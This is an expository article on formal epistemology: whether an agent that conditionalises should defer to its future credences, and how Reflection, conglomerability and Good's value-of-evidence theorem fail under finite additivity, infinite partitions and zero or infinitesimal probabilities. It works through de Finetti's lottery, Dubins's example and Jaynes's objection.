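# Deferring to one's future self when some possibilities have infinitesimal or zero probability

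## Why an agent that updates on evidence normally trusts its future self

To defer to a future self is to let one's present beliefs or choices follow those one expects to have later. People do this whenever they put off a decision until they know more. A patient who postpones surgery until her biopsy results arrive is trusting her later judgment over her present one, because by then she will have read the results. Philosophers and statisticians have proved that such trust is rational for an agent that revises its beliefs in the standard way and knows that it will. The agent's present beliefs agree on average with its later ones, and it can expect to choose at least as well by waiting for free evidence as by choosing now. The simplest form of the proof assumes finitely many possible pieces of evidence, each with a positive probability. It is much less settled whether deference is rational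 when the agent may learn something to which it gave probability zero, or a probability smaller than every positive real number.

### Credences and the Reflection principle

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An agent's prior is the set of credences it holds before some piece of evidence arrives, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. We model what the agent might learn as a partition, which is a list of possibilities exactly one of which must be true. Each possibility is called a cell. For example, the two possible results of a yes-or-no test form a partition with two cells.

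The conditional credence P(A|E) is the agent's credence in A, supposing that E is true. It is usually calculated by the ratio formula, P(A|E) = P(A and E) / P(E), which is undefined when P(E) is zero. An agent conditionalises if, on learning E and nothing more, it adopts its old P(A|E) as its new credence in A.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known statement of trust in one's future self in a 1984 article, "Belief and the Will", and named the principle Reflection. Write P for the agent's present credences and Q for the credences it will have at some later time. Van Fraassen's original version, the value form, is

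P(A | Q(A) = r) = r.

An agent that trusts its future self treats that self as an expert. For example, supposing that it will be 80 per cent confident of rain tomorrow morning, it is now 80 per cent confident of rain. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, points out that such an agent's present credence in A must equal its expected future credence, which is the average of the credences it might come to have, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This is the expectation form of the principle. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) gives the same formula for betting, where the price a gambler now thinks fair for a ticket on A should be a weighted average of the prices the gambler might think fair later.

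A weaker version, the interval form, also suits people whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, proposed that one's current opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions one thinks one may come to have. He gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the six o'clock news and revises the figure overnight by fixed procedures. Suppose those procedures lead to a figure below 20 per cent by morning, whatever the overnight data. A listener deciding in the evening whether to carry an umbrella would normally take the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one. Here it is too high, and the forecaster could have known this before going on air. The forecaster's morning opinion that the chance of rain is below 20 per cent is a foregone conclusion,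 which is a belief an agent knows in advance it will reach whatever the evidence.

### The proof for finitely many pieces of evidence

An agent that conditionalises cannot get into the forecaster's position, at least in the finite case. Let the possible pieces of evidence be the cells E1, ..., En of a partition, each with positive probability. Any way for A to be true falls into exactly one cell, so P(A) is the sum of the probabilities P(A and Ei). By the ratio formula each of these equals P(Ei) × P(A|Ei), which gives the law of total probability:

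P(A) = P(E1) P(A|E1) + ... + P(En) P(A|En).

Suppose the agent is certain that it will conditionalise on whichever cell is true. Its later credence in A will be P(A|E1) if E1 is true, P(A|E2) if E2 is true, and so on. The right-hand side is therefore its expected future credence in A, and the left-hand side is its present credence in A.

A geologist is waiting for a survey of a possible oil field. She thinks the survey will come back positive with probability 0.25 and negative with probability 0.75. After a positive result her credence in oil would be 0.8, and after a negative one 0.4. Her credence now must be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. She expects the survey to change her credence, since neither result would leave it at 0.5. But she cannot expect it to rise or fall on average, because a 0.25 chance of rising by 0.3 exactly offsets a 0.75 chance of falling by 0.1.

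The value form follows in the same setting. The geologist will have credence 0.8 in oil exactly when the survey is positive, so her current credence in oil, given that she will have that credence, is her current credence given a positive result, which is 0.8. If several cells would lead to the same posterior r, her current credence given that she will have posterior r is an average of her credences given each of those cells. These all equal r, so their average is also r.

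Possible rises and falls in credence balance out even when the evidence so far leans one way, though this can be harder to see. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) considers an analyst who gives equal credence to two hypotheses about a coin-like process. On the first, the chance of success is exactly one half; on the second, the chance is unknown and every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Five successes in a row raise the analyst's credence in the second hypothesis from 1/2 to 16/19, about 0.84. A sixth success now has a probability of about 0.80 and would raise that credence to about 0.90. The analyst still has no reason to raise it in advance, because a failure, with a probability of about 0.20, would lower it to about 0.60, and the probability-weighted average of the two possible credences is exactly 16/19. The same holds if the analyst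 looks ahead a hundred observations instead of one.

### Good's theorem on free evidence

Trust in one's later beliefs matters mainly because it carries over to choices. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem connecting the two in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), and Torsell (2024) reconstructs the argument in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. If making an observation does not itself reduce utility, then observing before choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing at once. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of these numbers weighted by the agent's credences.

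The proof is short. Let u(j,i) be the utility of act j if hypothesis Hi is true, and for each act j and each possible observation Ek let

f(j,k) = the sum over all i of P(Hi and Ek) × u(j,i).

The quantity f(j,k) is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the possibilities in which the observation is Ek. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all observations, so the most it can expect is the largest value, over acts j, of the sum of f(j,k) over k. An agent that waits can learn Ek and then pick the act that is best by its new credences. Weighted by the probability of Ek, that act's expected utility is the largest value of f(j,k) for that k. An agent that waits can therefore expect the sum of these largest values over k. This is never less than the largest of the sums, because picking the best act for each observation cannot do worse than using one act for all of them.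 The two values are equal only if one act is best for every observation.

If the geologist's company gains 10 million dollars by drilling where there is oil and loses 10 million where there is none, drilling at credence 0.5 has an expected value of zero, the same as not drilling. After a survey, the company drills if the result is positive, for an expected gain of 6 million, and does not drill if the result is negative, since drilling would then lose an expected 2 million. A positive result has probability 0.25, so before the result arrives, this plan has an expected value of 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 million dollars.

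Others found the result before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a version in the 1920s, in a note published only much later (Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*). Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who spent a year in Cambridge around the time of Ramsey's death. Leonard Savage proved the result independently in 1954.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that an agent whose credences satisfy Reflection expects to do at least as well by choosing after it learns as by choosing now. The proof needs almost no other assumptions about how the agent learns. The expected utility of the best available act is a convex function of the agent's credence, so its average over several credences is never lower than its value at their average. Under Reflection, the agent's present credence is the average of its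 possible later credences, so the expected value of choosing later is at least the value of choosing now.

Skyrms also lists the theorem's assumptions. Making the observation must not change anything that matters. A man who strikes his only match to check that it is dry violates this condition, because the test uses up the match. The proof is set in Savage's decision theory, which separates acts from states of the world. The theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, where the agent treats its own acts as evidence about the world. The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalise and then choose the best act by its new credences.

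### What the agent must believe about itself

This last condition is needed for Reflection too. The law of total probability relates the agent's present credence to its present conditional credences. Reflection relates its present credence to the credences it expects to have, which may differ from those conditional credences. Van Fraassen argued in 1995 that any agent that changes its opinions solely by conditionalising automatically satisfies Reflection. According to Briggs, Jonathan Weisberg showed in 2007 that this argument conflates the opinions an agent might actually reach with those it thinks it might reach. An agent could always update by conditionalising and still wrongly suspect that somebody is about to tamper with its mind. Its expected future credence may then differ from its present one, even though its credences obey the probability axioms.

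Briggs's answer is a principle with the missing conditions written in, Qualified Reflection. It rests on three idealising assumptions. The agent knows its own present credences, including the conditional ones; the things it might learn form a partition; and it can reasonably be certain that conditionalising is the right way to update. Given these, the value form of Reflection holds for A if, for every cell B:

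- the agent is certain that its later conditional credence in A given B will equal its present one;
- on the supposition that it will become certain of B, the agent is certain that B is true.

The first clause amounts to confidence that the agent will conditionalise, and the second to confidence that its evidence will be true. Briggs's proof then works as in the finite case. If the agent's later credence in A will be r, then by the first clause it will have learned a cell B for which P(A|B) is already r. By the second clause, that cell is true. Averaging P(A|B) over all such cells gives r, provided that their total probability is not zero, since the calculation divides by it.

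Reflection can fail when an agent doesn't know her own credences. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe an agent who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, but will stay at credence 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected future credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but her present credence is 0.5. If she could tell after the toss that she was not certain of heads, she could work out that the coin had landed tails. One way for her to remain at 0.5 is to be unsure what her own credences are.

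The familiar counterexamples to unqualified Reflection each violate one of Briggs's clauses. Someone who expects to take a drug that will make her 99 per cent confident she can fly should not be confident of it now. A man eating spaghetti should not become less confident that he is eating it just because in a year he will have forgotten the meal and will estimate the probability that he had it from how often he eats spaghetti. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) also amends the principle for cases in which the later self has lost information. Van Fraassen preferred to keep the principle unchanged and to deny that what a person is disposed to affirm after losing control of their judgement counts as their opinion.

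Few agents can be fully certain that they will conditionalise on true evidence, but small doubts only slightly reduce how much they should defer to their future credences. Briggs derives a corrected rule, Distorted Reflection, that accounts for such doubts. Supposing that its later credence in A will be r, the agent should have a credence in A of r minus the amount by which it expects r to exceed what its evidence will support. For example, suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will completely convince you of whatever he reports. On the supposition that you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads should be 0.95, because a magician who is only guessing is still right half the time.

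Van Fraassen's original 1984 argument had no such conditions. It was a Dutch book argument, which supports a requirement on credences by showing that anyone who violates it will accept a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives probability d to its later credence in A being r, but its current credence in A, conditional on that, is a different number n. With bets on a one-dollar stake, some placed now and one placed later if the credence becomes r, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit of d times the difference between r and n. If d = 0.25, r = 0.8 and n = 0.5, the profit is 7.5 cents. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) recounts how some philosophers found Reflection implausible and concluded that all arguments from bets placed at different times must be flawed, including the one for conditionalising. Briggs keeps the argument for conditionalising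 but rejects the one for Reflection, because the second set of bets reveals only self-doubt. A person can suspect that her beliefs are or will be incoherent without being incoherent herself. That seems the better diagnosis, since the woman who expects to take the drug has made no mistake. When d is zero the bookmaker gains nothing, so even a sound argument of this kind would not constrain an agent's beliefs about later credences to which it gives zero probability.

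### Additivity, infinitesimals and regularity

The finite proof adds up the probabilities of separate cells. Finite additivity permits this for finitely many mutually exclusive events. For example, a fair die shows a one or a two with probability 1/6 + 1/6. Countable additivity extends the rule to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events. If a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, the probabilities that the first head comes on toss 1, 2, 3, ... are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., and they add up to 1, the probability that a head comes up at some point. Under finite additivity alone, an agent may believe that a lottery over all the whole numbers is sure to have a winning ticket even though each ticket has probability zero. Countable additivity rules this out, because an infinite sequence of zeros adds up to zero.

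Credences are conglomerable in a partition if, whenever P(A|cell) lies between a and b for every cell, P(A) does too. The geologist's credence of 0.5, for instance, lies between the conditional credences of 0.4 and 0.8. For an agent that is certain to conditionalise on true evidence from the partition, conglomerability is equivalent to the interval form of Reflection. The law of total probability guarantees conglomerability for finite partitions whose cells all have positive probability, but it can fail in infinite partitions. When it fails, the agent is certain that its future credence in A will fall within a range that excludes its current credence.

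An infinitesimal is a number greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If ε is infinitesimal, a billion copies of ε added together still come to less than one billionth. No real number is infinitesimal, but the hyperreals extend the real numbers to include infinitesimals and infinite numbers. They obey the same first-order laws as the real numbers, which are laws about individual numbers rather than sets of them. For example, every real number other than zero has a reciprocal, so ε has one too, and 1/ε is larger than any whole number.

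Infinitesimals appeal to those who accept regularity, the requirement that only impossible propositions receive probability zero. Suppose a pointer is equally likely to stop at any point on a circle. If credences are real numbers, each point must have probability zero, since any positive probability would add up to more than 1 over enough points. Yet the pointer will stop at one of them. An agent can avoid treating a possible outcome as impossible by giving each point an infinitesimal probability.

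### Improbable evidence and improbable hypotheses

Zero and infinitesimal probabilities raise one problem when they belong to the evidence and another when they belong to the hypothesis.

Suppose the agent will learn exactly where the pointer stops. With real-valued credences, every cell of its partition has probability zero, so the ratio formula gives no posterior for any cell, and every weight in the average is zero. The agent needs another source of conditional credences. It might replace the sum with an integral, or adopt a full conditional probability, which treats P(A|E) as basic and defines it for every non-empty E, even when P(E) is zero. Either way, agreement between prior and expected posterior no longer determines what the agent should believe after each observation. Metodiev and colleagues prove that if this agreement is required after every event the agent might learn, it determines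 the updating rule except on a set of observations with total probability zero. For example, if one of two cells has probability 1 and a posterior of 0.4, and the other has probability zero, the present credence is 0.4 whatever the second cell's posterior is.

A cell with infinitesimal probability does affect the present credence. If the first cell has a posterior of 0.4, and the second has probability ε and a posterior of 0.8, the present credence is 0.8ε + 0.4(1 − ε) = 0.4 + 0.4ε. The proof for finitely many cells still holds, because it uses only arithmetic that the hyperreals share with the real numbers. It does not extend automatically to infinitely many cells, because an infinite series of infinitesimals need not have a sum in the hyperreals.

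The second problem can arise even when all the evidence is ordinary. The analyst with the coin-like process began by giving credence 1/2 to the hypothesis that the chance of success is exactly one half. If the analyst had instead spread credence evenly over the values between 0 and 1, that hypothesis would have had probability zero, and no finite run of observations could have raised it. P(H and E) can never exceed P(H), so if P(H) is zero, P(H|E) is zero for every E with positive probability. Reflection then holds trivially, because the present credence and the expected future credence are both zero. An agent that is certain to conditionalise on such evidence also gives probability zero to ever coming to believe H, so the value form does not determine what it should think of a later self that believes H.

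A hypothesis with an infinitesimal prior can gain substantial credence, but only from evidence that itself had zero or infinitesimal probability. If P(H) = ε, then P(H|E) is at most ε / P(E), so H can reach a credence of one half only if P(E) is at most 2ε.

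## Infinite lotteries and evidence worth paying to avoid (1930 to 2008)

The proof of Reflection for finitely many pieces of evidence relies on the probabilities of the cells adding up to 1. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who helped found the subjective theory of probability, denied that they must add up to 1 when there are infinitely many cells. His position allows some opinions that seem quite reasonable. But an agent that holds them may be certain that its future self will disagree with it, even if it is sure to conditionalise on true evidence and gives every possible piece of evidence a positive probability.

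### De Finetti's lottery

De Finetti's best-known example is a lottery with one ticket for every positive integer. An agent that knows of no reason to favour any ticket may want to give them all the same probability. Each ticket must then have probability zero, although some ticket is sure to win. Countable additivity forbids this. However the agent spreads its credence, some finite set of tickets must receive at least 99 per cent of it, and the infinitely many others share the rest. De Finetti, quoted in *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson 2024), thought it strange that "a formal axiom, instead of being neutral", should impose such a bias. People accept equal probabilities for the tickets of a finite lottery. They also accept a pointer that is equally likely to stop anywhere on a circle, though each point has probability zero. He saw no reason to treat the positive integers differently.

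*The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (Regazzini 2012) shows how to build the lottery's probabilities out of ordinary ones. The construction starts with a fair lottery on the first n integers and lets n grow. The probability of any given ticket is 1/n, which tends to zero, and the probability of an even number tends to one half. For some sets the proportion doesn't converge. The share of numbers that begin with the digit 1, for instance, keeps moving between about 1/9 and 5/9. De Finetti proved that a coherent assignment of probabilities to some events can always be extended to any larger class of events, so the agent can give these sets probabilities too, although the construction doesn't determine which ones.

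"Coherent" has a precise meaning here. De Finetti treated a person's probabilities as prices. The person names a price P(E) for a ticket that pays 1 if E is true, and agrees to buy or sell any quantity at that price. For events E1, ..., En and stakes c1, ..., cn, positive or negative, the person's gain is

c1 (P(E1) − 1[E1]) + ... + cn (P(En) − 1[En]),

where 1[E] is 1 if E is true and 0 if it is false. The prices are coherent if no finite choice of events and stakes keeps this gain below some fixed negative number in every case. It follows that no probability is negative, that a certain event has probability 1, and that the probabilities of two exclusive events add up. If the events form an algebra, meaning that "not", "and" and "or" never lead outside the collection, these three properties also guarantee coherence. Countable additivity is not one of them.

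Regazzini dates de Finetti's change of mind to the second half of 1929. De Finetti had been deriving the distribution of an integral from the distributions of approximating sums, and he began to doubt that the step to the limit was valid. His 1930 paper on such steps contains an example about coin tosses. Suppose the infinite lottery selects a toss. The coin is fair before that toss, lands heads on it, and lands tails on every toss afterwards. Since the selected number is almost certain to be larger than any given number, the agent's probabilities for any finite number of initial tosses are exactly those for a fair coin. Yet the agent is certain that heads will eventually stop and that the long-run share of heads will be zero. No finite run of tosses would change the agent's mind about this. Under countable additivity, given the same probabilities for finite runs, the agent would have to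 be certain that the long-run share is one half.

An agent who thinks the lottery is fair prices each ticket at zero, so a bookmaker who can place infinitely many bets can take every ticket for nothing and collect a dollar when one wins. De Finetti replied that this argument assumes that any sum of fair bets is fair. He thought this only approximately true even for finitely many bets, because people dislike risk. The approximation is good enough for his other rules, which need at most three small bets at a time, but he thought that extending it to infinitely many bets would beg the question. The pointer on the circle gives his reply some support. A bookmaker who could bet on every stopping point at once would also win a dollar, and few people regard that as a reason to reject the pointer's uniform distribution.

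Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, describe this as a general worry about requiring countable additivity, since the reasons for requiring it would also show that any union of events with probability zero has probability zero, however many events there are. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, argues that a slight generalisation of the Dutch book framework reconciles the betting argument with the lottery.

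Most of de Finetti's contemporaries adopted countable additivity. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet answered the 1930 paper, and the two exchanged four published notes. De Finetti asked anyone who claimed that probability has a given property to prove it from a stated conception of probability. Fréchet accepted that countable additivity does not follow from finite additivity. According to a review in zbMATH Open (2026), he considered rejecting countable additivity and checking it case by case, but chose to adopt it as an axiom and accept that some events may have no probability. Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms became standard, defended countable additivity only as expedient for research.

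### How conglomerability fails

De Finetti also noticed that his position allows violations of conglomerability, which can occur when a probability is merely finitely additive, meaning finitely but not countably additive. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, repeat an early example that de Finetti credited to the French mathematician Paul Lévy. In terms of lotteries, two players each draw a number from a fair lottery on the positive integers, and neither draw gives any information about the other. Let i be the first player's number and j the second's. If the first player looks and finds i = 7, only seven values of j are not larger, and their total probability is zero, so the first player becomes certain that j is larger. The same would happen with any other value of i. If the second player looks instead, that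 player becomes certain that i is larger, whatever the value of j.

If the probability that i < j is below 1 before anyone learns i or j, conglomerability fails in the partition by the value of i, where every cell gives the event probability 1. If it is above 0, conglomerability fails in the partition by the value of j, where every cell gives the event probability 0. Every probability is below 1, above 0, or both, so at least one of these failures is unavoidable. A person who gives the event probability one half, as the symmetry suggests, knows in advance that learning i would raise this credence to 1 and learning j would lower it to 0.

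Each possible observation in Lévy's example has probability zero, so one might attribute the problem to the rule for conditioning on such events. The mathematician Lester Dubins sent de Finetti an example in which every possible observation has positive probability. One of two procedures, A or B, will generate a positive integer, and the agent gives each procedure a prior of 1/2. Procedure A is de Finetti's lottery, so P(n|A) = 0 for every n. Procedure B produces n with probability 2^−n, which is the probability that a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. The agent will see the number but not the procedure.

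Suppose the number is 3. Its prior probability was

P(3) = P(A) P(3|A) + P(B) P(3|B) = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16.

This is positive, so the ratio formula applies in the ordinary way:

P(A|3) = P(A) P(3|A) / P(3) = 0 / (1/16) = 0.

The agent becomes certain of B. The same happens with every other number n, since P(n) = 2^−(n+1) is positive and P(n|A) is zero. The agent therefore knows before seeing anything that its credence in A will fall from 1/2 to 0. This is a foregone conclusion, and it violates all the forms of Reflection. The agent's expected later credence in A is 0, since that is the only value it thinks possible, but its present credence is 1/2. Its present credence in A conditional on its later credence being 0 is also 1/2, because it is already certain that its later credence will be 0.

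The finite proof breaks down at the addition step. The probabilities P(n) for n = 1, 2, 3, ... are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and they sum to 1/2, although the agent is certain that some number will appear. The missing 1/2 is the probability of A, none of which is assigned to any particular number. Giving each number an infinitesimal probability under A, instead of zero, would raise P(A|n) only to an infinitesimal.

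Nothing in the example suggests that the agent should distrust its future self's reasoning or information. The agent does not expect to be drugged or to lose any memories, and it satisfies both clauses of Briggs's Qualified Reflection.

De Finetti published the example in 1972 and conceded that it looks paradoxical. He wrote that such surprises are normal when one moves from the finite to the infinite, and that people call them paradoxes "only until we become accustomed to them". Howson finds this disingenuous, because being evenly divided about A while knowing that any observation will rule it out comes very close to a contradiction. He cites Jos Uffink's remark that a probability certain to be revised downward must already be too high. That remark does not establish which credence is wrong. A credence of zero in A would remove the conflict, but nothing the agent has learned about the two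 procedures counts against A.

De Finetti also proposed a way to bet on the two procedures. The agent picks a cut-off, such as 10, and bets on B if the number is at most 10 and on A if it is larger. If A is operating, the number exceeds 10 and the bet wins with probability 1. If B is operating, the bet wins with probability 1 − 2^−10. The overall chance of winning is about 0.9995, compared with 0.5 for an agent that conditionalises and therefore always bets on B. A higher cut-off gives a higher chance, so no cut-off is best. But an agent that follows this rule and sees the number 11 must bet on A, even though its credence in A given that number is 0. Whether the agent should stop conditionalising is a separate dispute.

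### How large the failure can be

Schervish and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, every merely finitely additive probability has the same defect as Dubins's example in some partition, so the defect does not depend on his particular choice of procedures. They also found how large the defect can be.

Their measure comes from a theorem of Kôsaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt, by which any finitely additive probability is a weighted average of two parts:

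P = α Pc + β Pd, with α + β = 1.

The weights α and β are unique, Pc is countably additive, and Pd is purely finitely additive. "Purely finitely additive" means that for any positive number, however small, there is a partition into countably many cells whose probabilities under Pd sum to less than that number. De Finetti's lottery is purely finitely additive because the probabilities of its tickets sum to zero.

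The weight β limits how far the agent's prior can stand apart from all its posteriors. Suppose that P(E) exceeds P(E|cell) by more than b in every cell h1, h2, ... of a countable partition. Multiplying by the probability of each cell and adding up gives

P(E and h1) + P(E and h2) + ... ≤ P(E) − b.

Consider the partition whose cells are "not E", "E and h1", "E and h2", and so on. The countably additive part of P has weight 1 − β, and its values on these cells sum to exactly that, so the probabilities of the cells under P sum to at least 1 − β. The inequality above implies that they sum to at most P(not E) + P(E) − b, which is 1 − b. Hence b cannot exceed β. The same argument, with "not E" in place of E, covers a prior that lies below all the posteriors.

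In Dubins's example, the agent's probability is half de Finetti's lottery and half a countably additive distribution, so β = 1/2. The prior of procedure A is 1/2 and every posterior is 0, so the gap is 1/2, the largest the bound allows. If the agent had given A a prior of 0.01, β would have been 0.01, and its credence in A would have fallen by only 0.01. An agent whose probability has only a small purely finitely additive part can therefore still use its future credences as a good guide to its present ones, even in the worst partition.

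The second half of the result is that failures come as close to β as one likes. Schervish and colleagues prove this for any probability that takes infinitely many values and is defined on a collection of events closed under countable unions. Their construction resembles Dubins's example. They take an event E that contains almost all of the purely finitely additive probability and cut it into countably many pieces whose probabilities add up to very little. They then group the pieces into cells and add to each cell a part of "not E" at least n times as probable as the cell's part of E. Conditional on any cell, E has probability below 1/n, although its prior probability is nearly β or more. If the probability takes only finitely many values, the result still holds when the probability is defined on all subsets of the space and has suitably consistent conditional probabilities given events of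 probability zero.

The theorem guarantees that a bad partition exists, but the agent may never face an experiment with that partition. For some purely finitely additive probabilities, one can pick any finite set of partitions beforehand and find conditional probabilities that are conglomerable in all of them. Mixing opinions can also create or destroy conglomerability in a given partition. An agent certain of procedure A would remain certain of it after seeing any number, and likewise for an agent certain of B. Both are conglomerable in the partition by observed number, but the agent that gives each procedure probability 1/2 is not.

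Dubins (1975), in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, proved that a finitely additive probability is an average of its conditional probabilities in a partition if and only if it is conglomerable there, in a version of conglomerability that covers random quantities as well as events. An agent that is certain to conditionalise therefore satisfies the expectation form of Reflection for everything it might estimate if and only if it satisfies this version of conglomerability. Dubins also found that in some partitions, certain probabilities cannot be approximated closely for every event at once by probabilities that are such averages.

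### Foregone conclusions and optional stopping

Foregone conclusions mattered to statisticians in practice because an experimenter can usually decide when to stop collecting data, and with some methods can make a favourable result more likely by continuing until one appears. Suppose a researcher tests whether the average of some quantity is zero, repeating a standard test at the 5 per cent significance level after each new observation and stopping at the first significant result. Even if the average is zero, a researcher willing to continue indefinitely is practically certain to get a significant result.

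In "Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion" (1996), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld asked whether a Bayesian agent, which updates by conditionalising, could design an experiment that was certain to raise its credence in a chosen hypothesis. If the agent's probabilities are countably additive, no experiment with countably many possible results is certain to raise or lower that credence, because the law of total probability holds.

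An experimenter may still hope for a good chance of success by choosing when to stop. Suppose the present credence in H is p, and the experimenter stops as soon as it reaches a higher value q. Let Sk be the event that this happens at observation k. At that point the credence in H is at least q, so P(H and Sk) is at least q × P(Sk). These events exclude each other, and together they cannot contain more of H's probability than there is. Therefore

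p ≥ P(H and S1) + P(H and S2) + ... ≥ q × (P(S1) + P(S2) + ...).

The sum in brackets is, by countable additivity, the probability that the credence ever reaches q, so that probability is at most p/q. An experimenter who starts with a credence of 0.05 and wants to reach 0.95 has at most a 5.3 per cent chance of doing so, however long the experiment lasts and whatever stopping rule they use.

The protection is stronger when the hypothesis is false. When the experimenter stops at q, the probability of "not H" is at most 1 − q. The chance of reaching q if H is false is therefore at most p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)), or about 0.3 per cent with these figures. These chances are calculated from the agent's own prior, so they reassure only someone who shares it.

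This argument uses countable additivity only once, to equate the sum of the P(Sk) with the probability of ever stopping. Dubins's example shows what happens without it. Suppose that, instead of announcing the number, someone answers the agent's questions one at a time: is it 1, is it 2, is it 3? The first answer is "yes" with probability 1/4, which would reduce the agent's credence in A to 0, and "no" with probability 3/4, which would raise it to 2/3. The average is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as Reflection requires. Each further "no" raises the credence in A, to 0.8 after two and to about 0.999 after ten. For any fixed number of questions, the agent's present credence in A equals its expected value after the answers.

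If the agent will keep asking until it hears "yes", its final credence in A is certain to be 0. The chance of stopping at question k is 2^−(k+1), and these chances sum to only 1/2, even though the agent is certain that it will stop eventually. For the hypothesis B, p is 1/2 and q is 1, so the bound allows at most a 1/2 chance of success, but the actual chance is 1. The agent can therefore trust its future self only if the number of questions is limited. A limit of a billion would be enough, even though the agent would almost certainly hear "yes" before then if B were true.

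### The price of not looking

An agent whose credences are certain to fall will later make choices that the agent would now like to prevent. The 1996 paper also discusses this problem. "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008), by the same three authors, returns to it and examines when a decision-maker should pay not to receive information. Good's theorem seems to imply that a decision-maker should never do so if the information is free and will be used properly.

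Suppose that the agent in Dubins's example values money in proportion to the amount and must choose between a ticket that pays 1 dollar if procedure A is operating and a sure 40 cents. If it chooses without seeing the number, the ticket is worth 50 cents and the agent takes it. If it sees the number first, its credence in A will be zero whatever the number is, so it will take the 40 cents. The agent can work this out beforehand, so it is willing to pay up to 10 cents, the difference between the two values, not to look.

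The smaller the sure payment, the more the agent would pay to avoid the observation. If the sure payment were 5 cents instead of 40, the agent would pay up to 45 cents to remain ignorant, and this amount approaches 50 cents as the sure payment approaches zero. That limit equals the one-dollar prize multiplied by the largest possible failure of conglomerability in the example.

Good's proof adds up what each possible observation contributes to an act's expected utility. Here each number n contributes P(A and n) × 1 = 0 to the ticket's expected utility, so the sum is zero, but the ticket is worth 50 cents. The proof's comparison of the best act for each observation with the best single act is still correct term by term, but it no longer bears on the agent's expected utility, because the sum leaves out half of the probability.

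The agent would still pay for some information about the number. If someone offered to reveal only whether the number exceeds 10, a "yes" would raise the agent's credence in A to 0.999, and it would keep the ticket. After a "no" it would know that B was operating and take the 40 cents. This plan has an expected value of 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.4995, or about 70 cents, so the agent should be willing to pay nearly 20 cents for the answer. Yet it would refuse to hear the exact number, which would also answer the simpler question, unless someone paid it at least 10 cents.

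A bookmaker can exploit this pattern without placing infinitely many bets. She sells the agent the ticket for 50 cents, which the agent considers a fair price. Once the number is known, the agent thinks the ticket is worthless and will sell it back for a cent. The agent loses 49 cents whatever the number is and whichever procedure produced it, and the bookmaker needs no information that the agent lacks. This resembles van Fraassen's betting argument for Reflection. Briggs answered that argument by saying that the loss reveals only self-doubt, but this answer does not fit an agent that fully trusts its own reasoning and evidence.

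De Finetti's restriction to finite sets of bets offers a partial defence of the agent's prior. Only two trades ever take place, but the bookmaker's plan specifies a purchase for each of infinitely many possible observations. If the agent could rule out all but finitely many of these observations, the plan would no longer guarantee a profit. The prior is therefore coherent by de Finetti's definition. The defence is only partial because an agent that has bought the ticket and is about to see the number can still foresee the loss as clearly as the bookmaker can.

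### Jaynes's objection

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought all of this rested on a mathematical mistake. In a draft chapter, *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), he argued that people produce failures of conglomerability by doing arithmetic directly on infinite sets. He compared this to a parlour trick that "proves" an infinite series has any sum one likes by cancelling infinitely many terms at once. Conglomerability never fails on a finite set, and his rule was to do every calculation with a finite number of terms and only then let that number grow.

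He first applied the rule to Lévy's example. A point is chosen from a grid with M columns and N rows, with all points equally likely, and the rule is applied to the probability that its column number i is smaller than its row number j. If M and N are both 100, this probability is 0.495. Given column 1 it is 0.99, given column 2 it is 0.98, and given column 100 it is 0. Some of the conditional probabilities are above the unconditional one and others are below it, however large the grid becomes.

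The limit also depends on the ratio of rows to columns. If M and N grow at the same rate, the probability that i < j tends to 1/2, but if there are always twice as many rows as columns, it tends to 3/4. Starting with an infinite grid leaves this ratio unspecified. Jaynes concluded that conglomerability only seemed to fail because the limit was taken too soon.

His second target was an example from a 1986 paper by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, which goes back to the statistician Mervyn Stone. Someone repeatedly tosses a four-sided die marked with an electron, a positron, a muon and an antimuon, and writes down the results. Whenever a particle and its antiparticle are adjacent, they annihilate and both vanish from the record. A player sees the record after one last toss and must say how likely it is that this toss caused an annihilation. Given the record before the toss, the probability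 is 1/4, or zero if that record was empty. A non-empty final record could have come from one record that was a symbol shorter, with no annihilation, or from any of three that were a symbol longer, with one. If all earlier records are equally likely, the probability of an annihilation is 3/4, or 1 if the final record is empty. The probability is therefore at most 1/4 given any earlier record, but at least 3/4 given any final record.

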